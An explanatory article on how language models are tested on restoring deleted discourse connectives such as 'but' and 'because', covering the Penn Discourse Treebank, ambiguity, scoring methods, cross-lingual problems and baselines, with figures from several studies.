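# How language models are tested on discourse connectives, and how the answers are scored

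## Connectives, cohesion and coherence, and how a language model fills a gap

A connective is a word or phrase, such as "because", "however" or "in contrast", that signals the link between two stretches of text. Researchers use connectives to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They delete the connective from a passage, have the model fill the gap, and compare its answer with the words that people use or accept there. Linguists call a passage with such a gap a cloze item. Scoring the answers is difficult because several words often fit.

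*Multi-token Mask-filling and Implicit Discourse Relations* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "John left, ___ Bob stayed", with "but", "so" and "because" as possible fillers. "But" contrasts what the two men did. "So" makes Bob's staying a result of John's leaving, while "because" makes it the reason John left. "Whereas" and "and" also fit, though "and" is vaguer than any of the others. If the writer used "but", a model that answers "whereas" keeps almost the same meaning, while one that answers "because" produces a grammatical sentence with a different meaning.

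A connective links two stretches of text, called its arguments, which here are "John left" and "Bob stayed". The link in meaning between them, such as contrast, result or reason, is called the discourse relation. A relation is explicit when a connective marks it, and implicit when the reader has to infer it, as in "John left. Bob stayed."

Deleting a connective does not quite turn an explicit relation into an ordinary implicit one, because writers can leave out only some connectives. Rohde, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse Coherence*, illustrate this with a recipe for frosting. A reader easily supplies "then" between "add sugar" and "beat the mixture". But the recipe ends by telling the cook to use this frosting, which won't melt, because "otherwise" the cupcakes will be soggy. If "otherwise" is deleted, the frosting seems to make the cupcakes soggy.

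### Cohesion and coherence

Connectives belong to a larger family of devices that hold a text together. In *Cohesion in English* (first published in 1976), Halliday and Hasan (2014) set out to explain what separates a text from a collection of unrelated sentences. Their first example is also from a recipe: "Wash and core six cooking apples. Put them into a fireproof dish." Readers have to go back to the apples to interpret "them". Halliday and Hasan call this dependence of one item on another cohesion, and a single instance of it a tie. A tie needs both ends, and they mention a radio comedian who opened his act with "So we pushed him under the other one", a sentence full of words that refer back even though nothing came before it.

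Halliday and Hasan sort cohesive ties into five kinds: reference (a word such as "them" that points to something else in the text), substitution (a stand-in word such as "one"), ellipsis (omitting words the reader can recover), lexical cohesion (repeated or related words) and conjunction. Connectives come under conjunction.

A text is coherent if its parts make sense together, whether or not any ties mark the connection. A passage can have either cohesion or coherence without the other. Koshik (1999), in *A Preliminary Investigation into the Effect of Grammatical Cohesive Devices*, reprints a sequence that begins "A cat is sitting on a fence. A fence is often made of wood" and goes on to carpenters and lumber stores. Each sentence repeats a word from an earlier one, but the sentences don't make sense together. Halliday and Hasan had used this sequence to argue that repeated words need help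 from grammatical ties such as pronouns. An example in a set of lecture slides, Gibson (2005), *Discourse coherence*, suggests that pronouns are not enough either: "Bill hid John's car keys. He likes spinach. She said it works well." The example is imperfect because "she" has nobody to refer to, but "he" could be Bill or John, and the second sentence is still baffling. If that sentence is changed to "He was drunk", the passage makes sense with the same pronoun.

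Koshik illustrates coherence with almost no cohesion using two sentences from the linguists Mann and Thompson: "I'm Officer Krupke. You're under arrest." The sentences have no connective and no repeated word, but readers understand that the first justifies the second.

Koshik also watched readers supply missing ties. Nine native speakers of English rewrote stories that refugees had dictated in beginners' English classes. One story, in five bare sentences, described walking from Cambodia to Thailand, sleeping by day and walking by night, and ended "Soldiers kill many people." Eight of the nine had no trouble with it. Four wrote out the causal link with words like "because" or "since", and others mentioned the link aloud but left it out of their rewriting. Nine readers and an easy story are limited evidence, but people can evidently grasp a relation without writing a connective for it.

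Critics of Halliday and Hasan conclude that connectives express relations that are already there. Koshik, building on Jeanne Fahnestock's work, adds that if the connective created the relation, readers could never notice a wrong connective. A connective test rests on the same assumption, that the arguments alone make some fillers better than others. This is more true of some passages than others. The two sentences in the Officer Krupke example fix the relation almost completely, but the arguments in "John left, ___ Bob stayed" leave it open, so the connective determines the relation.

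### The Penn Discourse Treebank

For English, many tests take their passages and terms from the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a corpus in which annotators have marked discourse relations by hand. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) distributes it. The corpus contains one million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the current version, PDTB-3, has about 53,600 annotated items, according to Webber, Prasad and Lee in *Ambiguity in Explicit Discourse Connectives*.

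Every relation in the scheme has exactly two arguments, Arg1 and Arg2. *Discourse Annotation in the PDTB*, by Prasad, Webber and Lee, defines Arg2 of an explicit relation as the argument to which the connective attaches grammatically, regardless of order. In "Because Bob stayed, John left", Arg2 is "Bob stayed", although it comes first.

When two neighbouring sentences have no connective between them, the annotators insert one that expresses the relation they infer. In an example from LDC's *Sample annotation of explicit relations*, parishioners chat at a church door and, in the next sentence, bell-ringers pull ropes in the tower. The annotators inserted "while". They do not add a connective to every pair, and they have a separate label for neighbouring sentences with no relation, such as one about a small Renoir on a wall and one about the size of a Mr. Rey's fortune.

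The annotators then give the relation a sense, which is the scheme's label for the kind of relation. Senses come in three levels, from general to specific, and a full label strings the levels together:

| Top level | Roughly | Example of a full label | A connective that can signal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | order in time | Temporal.Asynchronous.Precedence | then |
| Contingency | cause, condition, purpose | Contingency.Cause.Reason | because |
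| Comparison | difference, likeness, denied expectation | Comparison.Concession.Arg2-as-denier | but |
| Expansion | addition, detail, example | Expansion.Instantiation.Arg2-as-instance | for example |

The second level has 17 senses, not counting variants for beliefs and speech acts. The third level records only which argument plays which role. For example, Concession means that one argument raises an expectation and the other denies it, and "Arg2-as-denier" specifies that Arg2 denies it. Contrast has no third level because both arguments play the same role.

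In the John and Bob example, "so" gives Contingency.Cause.Result and "because" gives Contingency.Cause.Reason. The labels differ only at the last of their three levels, so a researcher who stops comparing at the second level will treat the two connectives as equivalent, even though they reverse cause and effect.

PDTB annotators label relations between one pair of text segments at a time and take no position on the structure of the whole text. In Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which Mann and Thompson developed in the 1980s, annotators instead join segments into larger and larger units until a single tree covers the whole text. Mann and Thompson accepted that a text may have several valid analyses, but Rohde and colleagues observe that RST researchers normally produce just one, with one relation at each join.

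### Why several answers can be right

Connectives are ambiguous, which is part of the trouble. Liu and colleagues point out that "but" can convey up to eight relations in PDTB-3. Webber and colleagues show the same ambiguity in "since", which marks time in "since the most recent wave of friendly takeovers ended" and cause in "since the company has a healthier cash flow".

Liu and colleagues counted how common this is among the connectives that link separate sentences in PDTB-3. They divided them by length in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Of the 104 connectives that consist of one token, about 35% have only one sense. Of the 61 longer ones, such as "in contrast", about 60% do. A plain count exaggerates the problem if a word has one dominant sense and a few rare ones, so they also calculated the entropy of each connective:

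H(c) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

Here P(s) is the share of the uses of connective c that have sense s. A connective with one sense has an entropy of 0. Two equally common senses give 1 bit, and a 90–10 split gives about 0.47. The averages were 0.57 for single-token connectives and 0.34 for longer ones. Both look low, but they count every connective equally, so a common one like "but" has no more effect than a rare one.

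Ambiguous words are a problem for a test because they fit many gaps. Rohde and colleagues note that "and" can often stand in for either "but" or "so". If a model answers "and", there is little evidence of which relation it detected.

One relation can also have many connectives. Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021), in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, list "but", "however" and "although" for concession, and "so", "thus" and "therefore" for result. The words in each group are close in meaning but not grammatically interchangeable. "However" usually follows a full stop or a semicolon, so the punctuation around a gap can favour one near-synonym over another even when both express the same relation. The scoring rule determines whether "however" gets credit where the writer used "but".

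Two arguments can also stand in more than one relation at the same time. In "It's too far to walk. Let's take the bus", taking the bus is both a result of the distance and a substitute for walking, so "so", "instead" and "so instead" all fit. In the John and Bob example, by contrast, a reader who settles on "so" has to give up "because".

Rohde and colleagues tested whether people hold two relations in mind at once. They had 28 native speakers, screened for consistency, read passages with a gap before an adverbial such as "otherwise" or "instead". The participants picked the best filler from "and", "because", "but", "or", "so" and no conjunction, and for the "otherwise" passages they also named any others that expressed the same thing. One passage said, roughly, that proper placement of a testing device is important, ___ otherwise the results will be inaccurate. In the 16 passages of this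 type, about 99% of responses were "because", "or" or both, although the two words are not synonyms. The researchers think "or" comes from the meaning of "otherwise", which introduces an alternative, while "because" comes from the reader's inference that bad results are a reason for care, and that both are part of a single understanding of the passage.

In their passages with "instead", a small change to the opening could change the answer. After "They could have been playing football in the village green", every participant linked "instead they played in the street" with "but". Other participants saw a version that began "They didn't like playing football", and they all chose "so". Not every pair split this cleanly, but the tendency was strong overall. Participants could choose from only five conjunctions, which did not include "whereas", and a longer list would have spread the responses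 more widely.

Some disagreement arises because people link different stretches of text. In a passage from the same project, the baseball player Griffey says that his leg is not shaking and makes everyone laugh, "___ indeed his right foot was shaking". Thirteen of 28 people chose "because", which makes the shaking foot the reason for the laughter, and eleven chose "but", which makes it contradict what Griffey said.

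The PDTB captures only some of this. Its annotators may give a relation two senses, but only 4.9% of the implicit relations in PDTB-3 have two, a figure cited in *Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Multi-Label Hierarchical Learning* (Costa and Kosseim, 2025). The low figure probably reflects how the annotators worked more than how often relations coincide. The PDTB-3 team found many unmarked relations when they looked for them alongside conjunctions such as "and". Prasad and colleagues report that these extra relations make up about 20% of the new annotations for joined verb phrases. In one example, the annotators added an implicit "then" where the text has "and continued".

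### What text the model uses at the gap

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could fill a given position. Models differ in which part of the passage they use to do this, which matters for connectives because the second argument comes after the gap.

A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides. An autoregressive model, such as GPT, predicts each token from the text before it. The sentences "It was raining, ___ we stayed in" and "It was raining, ___ we went out anyway" are identical up to the gap, so an autoregressive model that only continues the text must give "so" the same probability in both. BERT can prefer "so" in the first and "but" in the second. This is why Pandia and colleagues tested only masked models.

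Autoregressive models can still take the test if the researcher inserts each candidate in turn and has the model calculate how probable the completed passage is. With L for the text to the left of the gap, R for the text to the right and c for the connective, the quantity to compare is

P(c | L) × P(R | L, c)

The second factor takes the other argument into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "It was raining," a model gives "so" a probability of 0.20 and "but" 0.10, and that "we went out anyway" has a probability of 0.0001 after "so" and 0.002 after "but". The products are 0.00002 for "so" and 0.0002 for "but", so "but" scores ten times higher, even though it was less probable after the first argument alone. Another way to include both arguments is to put the whole passage into a question, with the gap marked, so that both come before the model's answer.

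A masked model such as BERT puts exactly one token in each masked position, so it cannot fill one with "in contrast" or "for example" unless someone modifies the model. Liu and colleagues added multi-word connectives to BERT's list of possible outputs and trained only the part of the model that handles the additions.

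## Building the test: passages, connectives and the way the model answers

The builder of a connective test chooses the passages, the connectives that count as possible answers, and how the model gives its answer. Some of these choices can change a score by twenty percentage points or more, separately from any effect of the scoring rules, such as whether to accept "whereas" where the writer had "but".

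### Passages

The easiest passages to collect come from published text that already contains connectives. Pandia and colleagues took 17,476 passages from PDTB-2, an earlier version of the Penn Discourse Treebank, and hid the connective in each. The answer to each item is the connective that a competent writer chose, and the connectives are about as predictable as those in the text that language models learn from.

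With such text, a model can get an item right without recognising the relation that the connective marks. The most accurate model in that test was RoBERTa-large, a refined relative of BERT. It restored 79% of the connectives that marked a conjunction, a relation that "and" or "also" can signal, but only 34% of those that marked a result. When BERT and RoBERTa got an item wrong, their top choice was very often "and". A model that often picks "and" will do well on conjunctions whether or not it recognises them. A single word can also reveal the answer. In "It was raining, ___ we went out anyway", the word "anyway" points to "but" almost regardless of the first clause.

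Wrong answers are hard to interpret too. In an example from *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a speaker prefers Dubai to New York and then mentions snowy winters. "Because" is a better link than "although", but only for a reader who knows that New York has snowy winters and Dubai doesn't. A model that can use "because" correctly may still fail here because it lacks information about Dubai's winters.

Researchers can also take text that never had a connective and have the model supply one. This avoids the odd readings that deletion can create, such as the frosting that seems to make the cupcakes soggy. But the model's answer can then be compared only with a connective that an annotator inserted, not one the writer chose, and sometimes no connective belongs there. *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025), a benchmark covering 12 languages, therefore includes some pairs for which the right response is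 "no implicit connective". One such pair, from a conversation, is "Leah" followed by "She snoozing on the floor?" In another item, the recorded connective between "The French then moved" and "to capture Mexico City" is "in order", although "so as" would fit just as well.

Text with a deleted connective and text that never had one also contain different mixtures of relations. Zeldes (2026) presents *DiscoExplorer*, a search tool for discourse data in 16 languages, and shows that writers in the PDTB mostly mark concession, condition and conjunction with a connective, but more often leave causal relations unmarked. A test made by deleting connectives will therefore have relatively many gaps for "but" and "if", while one made from unmarked text will have more for "because". A model's overall scores on the two are not comparable, even if the tests are otherwise the same.

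Researchers write minimal pairs to test whether a model responds to meaning rather than to telltale words. Pandia and colleagues adapted 30 from a psycholinguistic experiment by Drenhaus and colleagues. In one, Mr. Brown wants to look for new glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. "Therefore" or "so" fits the gap before the next sentence if he goes to an optician, and "however" or "but" fits if he goes to a shoe store. The two versions share nearly every word, so a model that favors one connective regardless of context can't get both right. Most of the models failed on nearly all the pairs, though 30 pairs is a small sample and these cover only cause and concession.

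Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, made pairs from real text by changing only the connective. For example, they replaced "however" with "since" in a European Parliament speaker's sentence, "We were also outraged, however, at the tolerance of the left". A good model should assign higher surprisal (lower probability) to what follows the wrong connective. This method produces many items quickly, but some of them reveal little about how a model handles discourse. When they replaced a causal "as" with "since", GPT-2 assigned higher surprisal to the altered version in only 28% of cases, which is hardly a failure because "since" can also express cause. When the original "as" was a preposition, GPT-2 was right 98–99% of the time, probably because replacing a preposition with "however" or "although" makes the sentence ungrammatical.

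### Connectives

The candidate set is the list of connectives the model chooses from. It had seven members in Beyer and colleagues' test and 66 in Pandia and colleagues'. A longer list makes lucky guesses less likely but adds near-synonyms. If "but", "however", "yet" and "nevertheless" are all on the list, a model can recognise a concession and still pick the wrong word for it. Costa and Kosseim use 28 candidates, including "an exception is that" and "this illustrates that", phrases that writers rarely use but that leave little doubt about the relation.

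BERT predicts one token per mask, so tests for masked models usually leave out connectives of more than one word. Kurfalı and Östling (2021), in *Let's be explicit about that*, started with the 100 connectives in the PDTB guidelines and kept the 65 that are single words.

The phrases that drop out tend to be the precise ones. *Probing Discourse Coherence through the Multi-Token Predictions of Language Models* (Liu, 2024) compares two coherent ways of continuing "The weather forecast predicted rain." One is "But the event continued as planned", and the other starts with "Despite this" instead of "But". In PDTB-3, "but" has eight possible senses and "despite this" has one, so "despite this" is much better evidence that the model has detected a concession.

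Leaving out phrases can also distort scores. Without "for example" and "for instance", a model has few ways to introduce an example. If the researcher accepts any connective that can express the annotated sense, as Liu and colleagues do, a word with eight senses has more chances to be right by luck than a phrase with one.

#### Letting a masked model predict phrases

BERT fills a gap by computing a vector, which is a list of numbers, for the masked position. It compares this with a stored vector for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. In simplified form, the probability of token w is

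P(w) = exp(h · v_w) / Σ exp(h · v_u)

Here h is the vector for the gap and v_w is the stored vector for w. Their dot product, h · v_w, is larger when the two vectors match better. The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. "In contrast" has no stored vector, so BERT can't give it a probability.

One remedy is to put two masks in the gap, but the researcher then has to fix the length of the answer in advance, and BERT predicts each mask independently, so it might combine half of "in contrast" with half of "for example". In *Simple and Effective Multi-Token Completion from Masked Language Models*, Kalinsky, Kushilevitz and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to predict the number of missing tokens and then filled the masks one after another. The classifier was right only 64.7% of the time, which is understandable because answers of different lengths can fit the same gap, as "Texas"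 and "New York" do in a sentence about a US state.

Their better solution, the extended-matrix decoder, gives each new phrase its own stored vector, so the model can score "in contrast" as a candidate for the gap as if it were a single token. On a test with about 93,000 possible phrases, mostly nouns and names, the extended BERT ranked the original phrase first 12.6% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the method with several masks. T5-3B, a far larger model that can fill gaps of any length, scored 11.6%.

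Liu and colleagues applied this decoder to connectives in 2025. They collected about 838,000 sentence pairs from English Wikipedia in which the second sentence opened with a multi-word connective. They hid the connective and trained the decoder on 80% of the pairs to restore it. They tested the system on 15,555 sentence pairs from PDTB-3 that had no connective. An answer counted as correct if it could signal the sense the annotators had chosen. The table gives the share of correct first choices at each level of the PDTB's sense labels.

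| Level of the sense label | Ordinary BERT, single tokens | Extended BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 52.1% | 74.5% |
| Second | 44.8% | 62.4% |
| Third | 40.6% | 59.0% |

The extended model's answers were also less ambiguous. Liu and colleagues checked this on passages whose second sentence opens with a fronted phrase, such as "For the leadership". When both models were right, ordinary BERT's answers had an average of 13.8 possible senses, compared with 4.9 for the extended model's.

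The comparison isn't quite fair, because one system was trained on hundreds of thousands of connectives and the other was BERT without that extra training. Liu notes that ordinary BERT sometimes has no connective among its top five predictions. Training on gaps that always held a connective would fix this even if the connectives were single words. A version of BERT trained on the same number of single-word connectives would show how much of the improvement comes from using phrases.

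The results for particular relations suggest that the phrases matter. For Instantiation, where the second sentence gives an example, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 76.7%. For temporal relations it fell from 51.9% to 31.4%, because English mostly expresses these with single words such as "before" and "after". A candidate list with both words and phrases would probably do better than either list alone.

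### How the model answers

#### Ranking words in a mask

The simplest way to test a masked model is to rank the candidate connectives by the probability the model assigns to each one in the gap. This needs no extra training, so the result reflects what the model had already learned from ordinary text.

Researchers have to decide how to treat words outside the candidate set. Kurfalı and Östling rescale the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose BERT gives "but" a probability of 0.03 and "so" 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.95 over words that aren't connectives. If "but" and "so" are the only candidates, rescaling turns their probabilities into 0.6 and 0.4. The model now looks fairly confident of "but", although it gave the two connectives a combined probability of only 0.05. If the researcher instead takes the top prediction from the whole vocabulary, the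 same model may well get the item wrong.

#### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to pick a connective using the language model's internal representation of a passage. The language model stays frozen. The extended-matrix decoder is close to a probe, since it learns to pick connectives using the vectors of a frozen BERT.

A probe can find information that a model holds but does not use when it fills a gap. However, the probe may learn shortcuts from its own training examples. Pandia and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Patterson and Kehler, whose classifier could predict whether a connective was present from shallow linguistic features alone. A sensible check is to train the same probe on a language model with random weights, because its score there can't come from anything the language model has learned.

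Fine-tuning adjusts the language model's own weights on connective examples, which makes it even harder to separate what the model already knew from what it learned from those examples. Pandia and colleagues avoided any such training because they wanted to know what models had learned from ordinary text.

#### Prompting with a list

With a chat model, the researcher can put both arguments and the candidate set into a prompt. The set can include phrases as easily as single words, and "no connective" can be an option. Of these methods, only prompting works when a company offers its model purely as a chat service, without access to its probabilities or internal vectors.

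Costa and Kosseim prompt the model to give each of 28 connectives a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The model writes these numbers as text, so they may differ from the probabilities it would assign to the connectives when continuing the passage. When a model writes 0.7 for "because", that connective may also be correct more or less than 70% of the time.

The score also depends on the prompt. When Bu and colleagues added a few solved examples, GPT-5's score rose from 21.2% to 24.4% on the English items that called for an inserted connective, and from 10.2% to 23.2% in the other languages. The examples probably showed the model which connectives the annotators preferred and when they used none, since a few examples can't have doubled its grasp of discourse.

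#### Comparing whole passages

The last method is to insert each candidate in turn and compare how probable the completed passages are, as Kurfalı and Östling do with GPT-2. The probabilities involved are tiny, so it is easier to add their logarithms than to multiply them. With A1 for the argument before the gap, A2 for the one after it and c for the connective, the score for each connective is

log p(c | A1) + log p(A2 | A1, c)

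All the terms are negative, and the score closest to zero wins. Here is an invented example with two candidates:

| Connective | Connective after A1 | A2 after A1 and the connective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | −1 | −33 | −34 |
| because | −2 | −30 | −32 |

Given only the text to the left, "and" is more probable than "because", with a log probability of −1 compared with −2. But the second argument is much more probable after "because", so the whole passage has a higher log probability with "because" (−32) than with "and" (−34). With natural logarithms, a difference of 2 means that the passage with "because" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. If these are the only candidates, "because" gets about 88% of the probability and "and" gets 12%. From the left context alone, "and" would have had 73%.

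Multi-word connectives fit into the same formula. The first term for "in contrast" is the log probability of "in" plus the log probability of "contrast" after "in". If a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, their log probabilities add up in the same way.

Beyer and colleagues use only the second term. They average the surprisal (negative base-2 log probability) of the tokens after the connective. The text after the gap is identical in both versions of a pair, so averaging does not change which version scores better. Dropping the first term removes the advantage that words like "and" have for being common. If the two terms were −1 and −31 for "and", and −4 and −30 for "because", then "because" would score higher on the second term alone, but "and" would score higher on the sum, by −32 to −34. The second term shows more directly whether the connective changed what the model expected next, though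 the sum is a better guide to what the model would write.

Masked and left-to-right models can give different results even when both use the whole passage. In Kurfalı and Östling's test on unmarked PDTB relations, the best version of BERT chose the annotators' connective 19.6% of the time, compared with 14.9% for the largest GPT-2. They suspect that BERT does better because it was trained to fill gaps, which is almost exactly the task.

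### Carrying the test into another language

Translating the passages and the list of connectives is not enough to produce an equivalent test, because languages differ in which meanings each connective can express.

Connectives don't match word for word across languages. English "but" corresponds to at least two words in German. "Sondern" follows a negation and corrects it, as in "nicht Tee, sondern Kaffee" ("not tea but coffee"), while "aber" covers most other uses. A German test that offers both words as candidates tests a distinction that the English original doesn't, and a model can choose the wrong word even if it understands the contrast. Researchers' lists of connectives may also be incomplete. Shi, Yung and Demberg (2018), in *Acquiring Annotated Data with Cross-lingual Explicitation for Implicit Discourse Relation Classification*, found an English passage with "What is more", which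 was not on the PDTB's list, so their software treated the relation as unmarked.

Some languages express relations between clauses with verb endings. In Turkish, "Yağmur yağınca eve döndük" means "When it rained, we went home". The ending "-ınca" on the verb "yağ-" ("to rain") means "when", and its vowels change to match the verb, so there is no separate word to delete. If the researcher removes the ending, the model has to complete a verb, which is partly a test of Turkish grammar. Skipping such sentences would leave a very common way of linking clauses in Turkish out of the test.

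Speakers can also leave a relation unmarked where a translator would mark it. Zeldes gives an English example from conversation, "you take this painting, I want that recorder", where the first clause means "if you take this painting". A translator who adds the word for "if" makes the implicit relation explicit.

Shi and colleagues looked for cases like this on a large scale. They took proceedings of the European Parliament in English, French, German and Czech, had software translate the other versions back into English, and searched for relations that had a connective in the back-translation but not in the original English. They found roughly 14,500 through French, 16,800 through German and 14,400 through Czech. All three languages indicated the same relation in only 1,298 cases. Mistakes by the translation and labelling software account for some of the disagreement, but translators also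 make different choices. The German versions added markers of conjunction especially often, which fits earlier findings that German marks this relation with connectives where English tends to rely on words that refer back.

Word order can reveal which connective is missing. German has two common words for "because", and the verb goes in a different place after each: "weil ich krank bin" but "denn ich bin krank", both meaning "because I am ill". If either word is removed, the position of "bin" shows which one it was. A model can use this clue without working out whether the illness explains the rest of the passage.

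The connective's position causes problems in English too. Kurfalı and Östling excluded 2,558 explicit relations, 13.85% of the total, because the connective did not stand between the first argument and the second, as in "Because Bob stayed, John left." Two-part connectives, such as "if" and "then", are also a problem, because a researcher who deletes only "if" leaves "then" as a strong hint.

Tokenisation puts some languages at a disadvantage. English "because" is a single token for many models, but the usual Swahili equivalent, "kwa sababu", is two words and so normally at least two tokens. A test limited to single-token connectives would keep "because" and drop "kwa sababu". The problem extends beyond connectives, because many models split text in less common languages into more and smaller pieces. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) compares how well the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 tokenisers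 cover Arabic, German, Japanese and Swahili, and reports that coverage is worst for Arabic and Swahili. Comparing whole passages avoids the single-token limit, but a model may still be weaker in a language that its tokeniser splits into many small pieces.

### Baselines

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what a model could get without understanding the passage. Random guessing is right about 1.5% of the time with 66 connectives to choose from, and about 3.6% with 28. Minimal pairs need a different calculation because the model has to get both items right. Pandia and colleagues allowed two causal connectives and three concessive ones, so a model choosing at random among the five would get both the causal and the concessive item right 24% of the time (2/5 × 3/5). A model that always gives the same answer gets 50% of the individual items right but none of the pairs.

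A model that has learned only that "and" is common will beat blind guessing, so researchers should also report what a single constant answer would score. Kurfalı and Östling reported this for the PDTB relations to which annotators had added a one-word connective. They counted how often each model chose the annotators' connective, and how often the most frequent sense of the connective it chose matched the annotated sense at the top level.

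| Method | Same connective | Same sense |
|---|---|---|
| Always "and" | 9.4% | 53.2% |
| Always "but" | 7.0% | 14.0% |
| Best BERT version | 19.6% | 48.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 17.2% | 46.1% |
| Largest GPT-2 | 14.9% | 39.5% |

The models score higher on connectives than the baselines that always give the same answer. On senses, however, always answering "and" scores 53.2%, higher than any of the models, because "and" usually signals Expansion and more than half of these relations are Expansion relations. Kurfalı and Östling take the fairly high sense scores as a sign that the models choose suitable connectives even when they miss the annotators' word, but this is hard to conclude from these figures alone when always answering "and" scores higher.

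The models look better on their other measure, the macro-averaged F-score. For each of the four top-level senses, it combines how many relations of that sense a system finds with how often the system is right when it names that sense, and it weights the four senses equally. Always choosing Expansion scores only 17.4 out of 100 because it misses every relation of the other three senses, while their best system, built on GPT-2, scored 41.1. So the models do distinguish relations to some extent, but plain accuracy on an unbalanced set doesn't show it.

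The constant-answer baseline also depends on how finely the test divides the senses. Shi and colleagues found that always choosing the most common sense was right about 26% of the time when the test used 11 second-level senses instead of four top-level ones.

DiscoTrack shows why this baseline would be useful for chat models as well. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 11.7% across all languages on inserting connectives, while mt0-XL, a much smaller model from 2022, scored 19.9%. mt0-XL probably doesn't understand discourse better than GPT-5. It may have answered "no implicit connective", or some other common answer, more often. This is difficult to tell because the main results don't include the score a model would get by always giving the same answer.

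The remaining baseline is human performance. *Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2* (2020) offers a good way to measure it, although the study's purpose was to check connectives that GPT-2 had written. The researchers hid each connective, and five people independently filled the gap with the one that seemed most natural, or answered "NONE" if the two parts seemed unrelated. In most cases, people inferred a relation and agreed on it. Five answers per item show which gaps have a clear solution and which ones readers disagree on, and a model shouldn't lose much credit for missing a gap that readers disagree on.

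Bu and colleagues had two people solve 30 English items for each task in DiscoTrack. People beat every model at inserting connectives, but they also scored lower on this task than on any other. Bu and colleagues attribute the low human score partly to subjectivity. With only 30 items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the size of the gap between people and models is uncertain. The comparison is also fair only if people see the same amount of text and the same list of connectives as the model. Someone free to write any connective may answer "whereas" and be marked wrong because the list had only "but".

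## Scoring against the connective the writer used

The simplest way to score a connective test is by single-answer accuracy, the share of items on which the model gives the connective used in the original text, the only answer counted as correct. A model that restores 660 of 1,000 deleted connectives has an accuracy of 66%.

Scoring against the writer's connective takes little work because any text with connectives already contains the answers. A computer can score the responses, and two researchers who run the same model on the same items get the same score. In *DisSent*, Nie, Bennett and Goodman (2017) used software to extract several million sentence pairs from unpublished novels, each with the connective that the novelist had used. They trained a model to choose among 15 connectives, and it chose the original connective 67.5% of the time. The DiscoTrack benchmark by Bu and colleagues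 still uses this method, with one recorded connective per gap.

Nie and colleagues warned that even people could not get every answer right, because several connectives can fit the same gap. A longer candidate set makes this worse because it contains more near-synonyms. According to the description of Hugging Face's *discourse_marker_qa*, a small connective test, a version of RoBERTa that chose among 174 connectives was right only 30% of the time, even after training on 10,000 examples of each. The texts and models differ, so the number of candidates doesn't account for all of the difference between 67.5% and 30%.

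### How often people restore the original word

Malmi, Pighin and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Prediction of Discourse Connectives*, measured how well people predict the writer's connective. They collected about 2.9 million pairs of neighbouring sentences from English Wikipedia. In roughly two-thirds of the pairs, the second sentence began with a connective. They narrowed 79 connectives to 19 that were common and distinct in meaning, keeping "for example" but dropping "for instance", and added "no connective" as a twentieth option.

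The test had 10,000 sentence pairs, 500 for each of the 20 options. For each pair, three native English speakers picked the most natural option. The model was a small neural network from before BERT. It matched words across the two sentences without using word order. The scores below are macro-averaged F1, which gives the 20 options equal weight. Because each option has the same number of pairs, the scores are close to plain accuracy (23.1% for the raters and 32.7% for the model on all the items).

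| Items | Number | Raters | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 23.7 | 31.8 |
| At least two of the three raters agreed | 5,714 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| As above, without items where the writer, the raters or the model had "no connective" | 3,204 | 42.0 | 36.7 |

The paper's abstract reports scores of 32 for the model and 30 for people. The 30 comes from the 5,714 items on which at least two raters agreed. On the full test, people scored only 23.7.

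People scored lower than such a simple model largely because they chose "no connective" too often. In one item, Lucey serves as Illinois Attorney General from 1913 to 1917 in the first sentence and joins a state commission in 1917 in the second. Wikipedia had "then" between the sentences, and the model chose it too. The raters preferred no connective, which reads well because the dates already give the order, but it counted as a mistake. *DiscoFuse* (2019) reports the same tendency in a similar task, where raters left out the connective in 69.2% of cases although only 38% of the original texts had none.

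The design of the test also put the raters at a disadvantage. Most neighbouring sentences in ordinary text have no connective between them, but 95% of the test items had one. The model had trained on 400,000 examples with the same balance, so it could learn how rarely "no connective" was the answer. The raters had only an instruction to choose that option sparingly. They outperform the model in the last row of the table, but that comparison favours them because it leaves out their most common kind of error.

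Even in the last row, people score just 42, and on the full test all three raters agreed on only 11.4% of the items. To restore the original word, a person or a model has to work out the relation and then guess which of several suitable words the writer used. Models are good at this kind of guessing. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people were worse than even small models, such as GPT-2-large, at predicting the next token of web text. A model can exceed human single-answer accuracy, and one that does may be better at predicting writers' word choices without understanding the passages any better.

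The mistakes are more informative than the total scores. Malmi and colleagues found that both the raters and the model often confused "instead" with "rather", and that the model also mixed up "however" and "nevertheless". In the test by Nie and colleagues, the most common confusion was "but" for "although". Most of these answers probably kept the writer's meaning.

### The overuse of "and"

Pandia and colleagues scored models this way on 17,476 PDTB-2 passages, counting a model as right if it gave the original connective a higher probability than any other candidate. The models are several generations old, but the results show how an overall score can mislead. The table covers the smallest and largest model of each family (ALBERT is a compact relative of BERT).

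| Model | All items | Conjunction | Concession | Result | Share of wrong answers that were "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 47% | 73% | 18% | 20% | 48% |
| BERT-large | 51% | 74% | 25% | 24% | 46% |
| RoBERTa-base | 61% | 76% | 43% | 30% | 35% |
| RoBERTa-large | 66% | 79% | 51% | 34% | 34% |
| ALBERT-base | 42% | 42% | 37% | 9% | 3% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 57% | 59% | 46% | 29% | 5% |

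All of these models did far better than one that always gives the same answer. According to the *PDTB annotation manual*, the corpus has 18,459 explicit connectives, of which 3,308 are "but" and 3,000 are "and". Always answering "but" would therefore be right about 18% of the time.

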